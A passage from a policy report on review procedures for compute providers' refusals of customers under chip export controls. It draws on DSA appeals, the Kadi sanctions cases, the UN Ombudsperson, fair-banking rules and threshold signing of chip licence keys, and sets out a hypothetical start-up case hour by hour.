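Evidence on how these appeals work therefore comes mainly from social media. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users contested 165 million moderation decisions in two years and that the platforms reversed about 30% of them. The reversals show that a second look often changes the result, but 30% is not the error rate for all decisions, since users presumably contest the ones they expect to win.

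In the first half of 2025, platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions to enforce their own terms, according to Agence Europe's *In Europe, DSA has been used past 2 years*. If cloud companies are at all similar, a safeguard that covers only legally required refusals would miss many of the cases where the company has the most discretion.

Outside review has been harder to make work. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body, hears disputes from users of six services, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube, but none from a cloud company, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). More than three quarters of its first 1,500 rulings went against the platform, according to Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute*. Some of the platforms' original decisions may have been right, because a platform can also lose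 by failing to cooperate.

In its first reporting period, Appeals Centre Europe could decide only 29 of 343 eligible YouTube disputes because YouTube sent it no content. YouTube replied that the center lacked the necessary privacy safeguards, the news agency AFP reported in *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*. Disputes over suspended accounts, which are the most like a compute cut-off, remain the hardest because the center still does not get the content it needs in the vast majority of them.

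A reviewer of compute refusals would need a legal right to see the provider's evidence and the power to enforce its decisions. The outside bodies that review platforms' decisions under the EU's Digital Services Act can't bind the platforms. A duty to give reasons would partly address the due process complaint without burdening providers much. It would do less for people who want governments to enforce the rules, because the company would still make the decision.

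### Kadi and the UN Ombudsperson

Courts have developed stricter procedures for people on sanctions lists. In October 2001, at the request of the United States, a UN Security Council committee listed Saudi businessman Yassin Abdullah Kadi as an associate of Al-Qaida, and the European Union froze his assets. In 2008, the EU's highest court annulled the freeze because nobody had told him the evidence against him or even the reasons for the freeze, according to Carter-Ruck's *Sheikh Yassin Abdullah Kadi Press Release* (2013). The European Commission then sent him a summary of the reasons and kept him on the list. He sued again and won in 2013.

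Under the second judgment, available from the legal database BAILII, an authority can act quickly on a suspicion and still treat the person fairly. It may impose a freeze before giving notice, but it must hear the person before deciding to keep the freeze in place. Its reasons must be "individual, specific and concrete", and if the person goes to court, the authority must show that they are well founded.

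That burden of proof would matter a great deal to the Denver start-up, because it can hardly prove that no group in Shenzhen secretly controls its funds. Under the Kadi standard, the authority would have to show a link to such a group, and one shared director would probably not be enough.

The UN Security Council created the Office of the Ombudsperson in 2009, after Kadi's first victory, to review requests for removal from the Al-Qaida list. The Ombudsperson collects information from governments, interviews the petitioner and makes a recommendation. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove someone has stood unless all 15 Council members agree to reject it, and they never have, according to Biersteker and van den Herik (2026), in *Enhancing the Legitimacy of UN Security Council Sanctions*. The committee removed Kadi in 2012, 11 years after listing him and before his final victory.

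The UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Rapport du Bureau du Médiateur* (2025) records that the process had produced 105 decisions by March 2025. The committee granted 72 requests and refused 33, so 69% of petitioners succeeded. The Ombudsperson asks whether there is a good reason to keep someone on the list now, and a person who once belonged there may have changed, so the success rate doesn't show how many of the original listings were mistakes.

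The UN Ombudsperson's process is far too slow for a training run. In the five most recent cases with a decision and published dates, the wait averaged 405 days and ranged from 382 to 427. Lack of money added to the delays. In one case, the Ombudsperson had to cancel an interview because the UN had no travel funds, and slow translations held up other work.

The office is also less independent than a court. The UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2024) criticizes the office's lack of full autonomy from the UN Secretariat. The committees that make the final decisions can stall. Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) reports that they barely functioned in the first half of 2026 because Council members couldn't agree on who should chair them.

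Most people on UN lists can't use the Ombudsperson, who handles only terrorism listings. In 2025, 536 of the 879 listings (61%) were for other reasons, and the office that handles those requests cannot make formal recommendations. All 13 court challenges to UN listings that ended between 2017 and 2023 concerned listings not related to terrorism. Biersteker and van den Herik take this as a sign that the Ombudsperson works, though some courts also refuse to hear people who have not gone to the Ombudsperson first.

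Private companies may keep treating someone as a risk after the UN has removed them from its sanctions list. Similarly, if BIS took a company off the Entity List, a neocloud might still refuse it because of the old entry. An independent reviewer would therefore need power over the companies' own lists, such as Nvidia's list of approved buyers in Asia. That would largely satisfy critics of private power, but supporters of private enforcement would worry that reviews would cause delays.

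### Fair-access rules

Another approach limits the reasons a company may use to refuse a customer. On August 7, 2025, President Trump signed an order on bank account closures, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*. It told regulators to stop banks from closing accounts over politics or religion and to have affected customers reinstated (Nelson and Moran, 2025, *Executive Order Briefing*). It also told regulators to stop considering "reputation risk", the chance that an unpopular customer will damage a bank's image.

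The OCC, which supervises national banks, said banks should base access decisions on "individualized, objective, and risk-based analyses". According to Woods Rogers' *“Fair Banking” Executive Order Directs Federal Regulators to Address Debanking* (2025), the OCC warned in September 2025 that unlawful or politicized closures could count against a bank that wanted to open branches or merge. By April 2026, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had issued a final rule that removed reputation risk from their supervision. The Federal Reserve had proposed a similar rule in February, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *OCC and FDIC Issue Reputational Risk Final Rule* (2026).

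It is too early to know whether many customers will get their accounts back under these measures. The final rule mainly restrains bank supervisors. This addresses the pressure banks complained about during Operation Choke Point, but the rule doesn't give refused customers a hearing.

A similar rule for compute could require an individual assessment before every refusal. Chip sellers could not then reject a neocloud just because it rents 50 chips to a games studio in Chengdu. They would have to explain what was risky about the studio. But the rule would need to cover customers' nationality, which the banking order does not, since it concerns politics and religion.

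Fair access would also cost money. The neocloud in the earlier example would lose about $500,000 on average by investigating and serving its small customer, so forcing it to do so without a safe harbor would in effect penalize it for accepting risk. During a shortage, a chip seller has to turn some buyers away anyway, so it could describe an exclusion as ordinary rationing unless it had to publish how it allocates chips.

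Critics of private power would welcome a rule limiting the grounds on which companies can refuse customers. Supporters of private enforcement would object to the loss of companies' freedom to choose their customers. People who want the government to make the rules should mostly approve, since elected officials would decide which grounds for refusal are acceptable.

### Shared control of a chip's licence key

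Cryptographers can split control of the key that signs a chip's renewable licences among several holders so that, for example, any three of five can sign a licence but two cannot.

The internet's address system has used shared control since 2010. ICANN, which runs it, keeps a master key at two sites in the United States. At least three of the seven trusted volunteers assigned to a site must take part before anyone can use the key there. In February 2020, a jammed safe delayed a scheduled signing by a few days, but the internet kept working because the existing signatures were valid for weeks more.

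Sharing a chip key involves a trade-off. If *n* people hold shares and *k* must sign each renewal, then *n* − *k* + 1 of them can stop a chip by refusing. For five holders who each have an independent 10% chance of being unavailable:

| Signatures needed to renew | Refusals needed to stop a chip | Holders who could together license a smuggled chip | Chance that absences alone block a renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
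| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.05% |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.9% |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 41% |

The five signers might be Nvidia, BIS, the government of the country where the chips are, an association of data center operators and an independent laboratory. Requiring all five to sign would let any one of them shut down a data center by refusing. Requiring three signatures balances that danger against the danger of requiring too few.

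Shared control would reassure critics who fear control by a single company and foreign buyers who fear control by Washington. Officials who want to enforce the rules themselves would probably object, because BIS could no longer stop a chip on its own. Shared control also would not by itself give an operator reasons or a hearing, since three holders can still refuse without explanation.

### Freezes and bans

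Most of these procedures would take too long for a customer in the middle of a training run.

| Procedure | Time to a decision | Share of a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|
| British bank report, if the agency does not object | 7 working days, or at least 9 days in all | 10% or more |
| Appeal against a BIS temporary denial order | 15 working days, or about 21 days in all | 23% |
| DSA outside dispute body | Up to 90 days, longer in complex cases | 100% |
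| UN Ombudsperson | 405 days on average in recent cases | 450% |

The temporary denial order is already part of US export law. BIS can use it to cut a company off from US exports for up to 180 days, without warning, to prevent an imminent violation. The company can appeal to an administrative law judge, who has ten working days to recommend a decision. A senior official then has five more to accept, change or reject the recommendation.

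A temporary freeze needs less evidence than a permanent ban because it does less harm and gives investigators time to gather more. This justification no longer holds if the freeze never ends. BIS issued a temporary order against the Iranian airline Mahan Air in 2008 and kept renewing it for more than 15 years. The airline may have deserved a ban, but BIS had in effect imposed a permanent one through a temporary procedure. A freeze on compute should therefore expire automatically unless a public body makes a new decision on fuller evidence.

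Freezing service and then holding a quick hearing helps only customers that already have service to restore. A neocloud waiting for its first chips would benefit more from published criteria and a deadline for the seller to answer.

### The Denver start-up, hour by hour

Suppose the law combined a provider's report, a limited freeze and a quick review. The start-up's case might proceed like this, starting when the compliance officer finds the shared director on day 40 of the training run:

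| Time since the discovery | What happens |
|---|---|
| Hour 0 | The officer passes the file to a colleague, who must agree before the provider acts. |
| Hour 2 | The provider reduces the start-up from 2,000 chips to 752, saves a copy of the model and blocks downloads of it. |
| Hour 3 | The provider reports to BIS. It tells the start-up what it found, which rule applies and which documents would help. |
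| Hour 24 | A BIS official either lets the reduced service continue or orders a full stop and gives reasons. |
| Hour 48 | The start-up sends its funds' partnership agreements and lists of investors. |
| Hour 60 | An independent reviewer hears both sides by video. |
| Hour 74 | The reviewer decides in writing. If the evidence does not show a Chinese parent, the start-up gets all its chips back. |
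| Day 14 | Any remaining freeze ends unless BIS has issued its own order. |
| Day 35 | If BIS has issued an order and the start-up has appealed at once, the start-up gets a final decision. |

The provider keeps 752 chips running because that is 94 full servers of eight H100s, with a TPP of about 11.9 million. Even a company with a Chinese parent can rent that much without a licence, as long as other restricted-country companies don't push the site's total over the threshold. BIS would have to approve the arrangement in advance, because the provider may already have broken the law by supplying 2,000 chips for 40 days.

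If the start-up is innocent, it loses 1,248 chips for 72 hours:

1,248 chips × 72 hours × $2.50 ≈ $225,000

That is about 6% of the $3.6 million cost of a wrongful 30-day suspension, though adapting the training run to fewer chips would take some engineering work. If the start-up is a front, it gets about 54,000 more chip-hours, or 1.3% of its planned run, before the reviewer decides, and it can't download the result.

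If the reviewer finds that the start-up has a Chinese parent company, the provider keeps the service below the threshold and the start-up can apply for a licence. Only BIS could impose a permanent ban, and the start-up could challenge the evidence for it. The provider should return the data the start-up brought, and BIS decides whether to release the model.

The timetable depends on BIS having someone available every day. If BIS misses the 24-hour deadline, the reduced service continues until the reviewer decides. The provider should also be safe from penalties for following the procedure. Otherwise, it will have a reason to go back to suspending the whole account.

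### Warnings, secrets, costs and foreign customers

Notice can warn a violator, such as a front company, which might then delete records, move its model or alert its partners. The provider can prevent some of this by saving the records and blocking downloads before it sends the notice. These steps help less if officials are watching a smuggling network and do not want any of its members to know. BIS could give the reviewer specific reasons and ask it to approve a short delay in the notice, but a blanket ban on telling customers would leave them in the same position as Jayesh Shah.

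Some of the evidence behind a refusal may be secret. Under the second Kadi judgment, judges can see secret evidence, decide whether the secrecy is justified and give the person a summary. They can also give the evidence less weight because the person could not answer it. If the authority will not show the evidence even to the judges, they must decide without it. A reviewer of compute refusals would need a similar right to see secret evidence. By September 2024, the UN Office of the Ombudsperson had made 22 standing arrangements with governments for access to classified information. Many disputes about who owns a customer should depend on ordinary company records, so secret evidence may be less common in compute cases than in terrorism cases.

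Appeals cost customers money even when the reviewer charges no fee. Petitioners had lawyers in 64 of the Ombudsperson's 112 cases. If preparing a response costs $10,000, that equals two hours of compute rent for the Denver start-up and 40 hours for a company with 100 H100s. Providers could pay the costs of customers who win, which would give providers a reason to check before acting. But this would also make small customers more expensive to serve, and a provider might respond by refusing more of them at sign-up, before they have an account to protect.

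Foreign customers may have no standing, the legal right to bring a case. Kadi was a Saudi, and the EU's courts still reviewed the European measure he challenged under European fundamental rights. The start-up that moved from Shenzhen to Singapore probably has no comparable constitutional claim in the United States. BIS could solve part of this problem by requiring, as a condition of chip licences, that operators promise every renter in its contract reasons for any refusal and a review of it. The start-up could then enforce that promise against the Osaka neocloud in a Japanese court, though it would still have little recourse against BIS itself.
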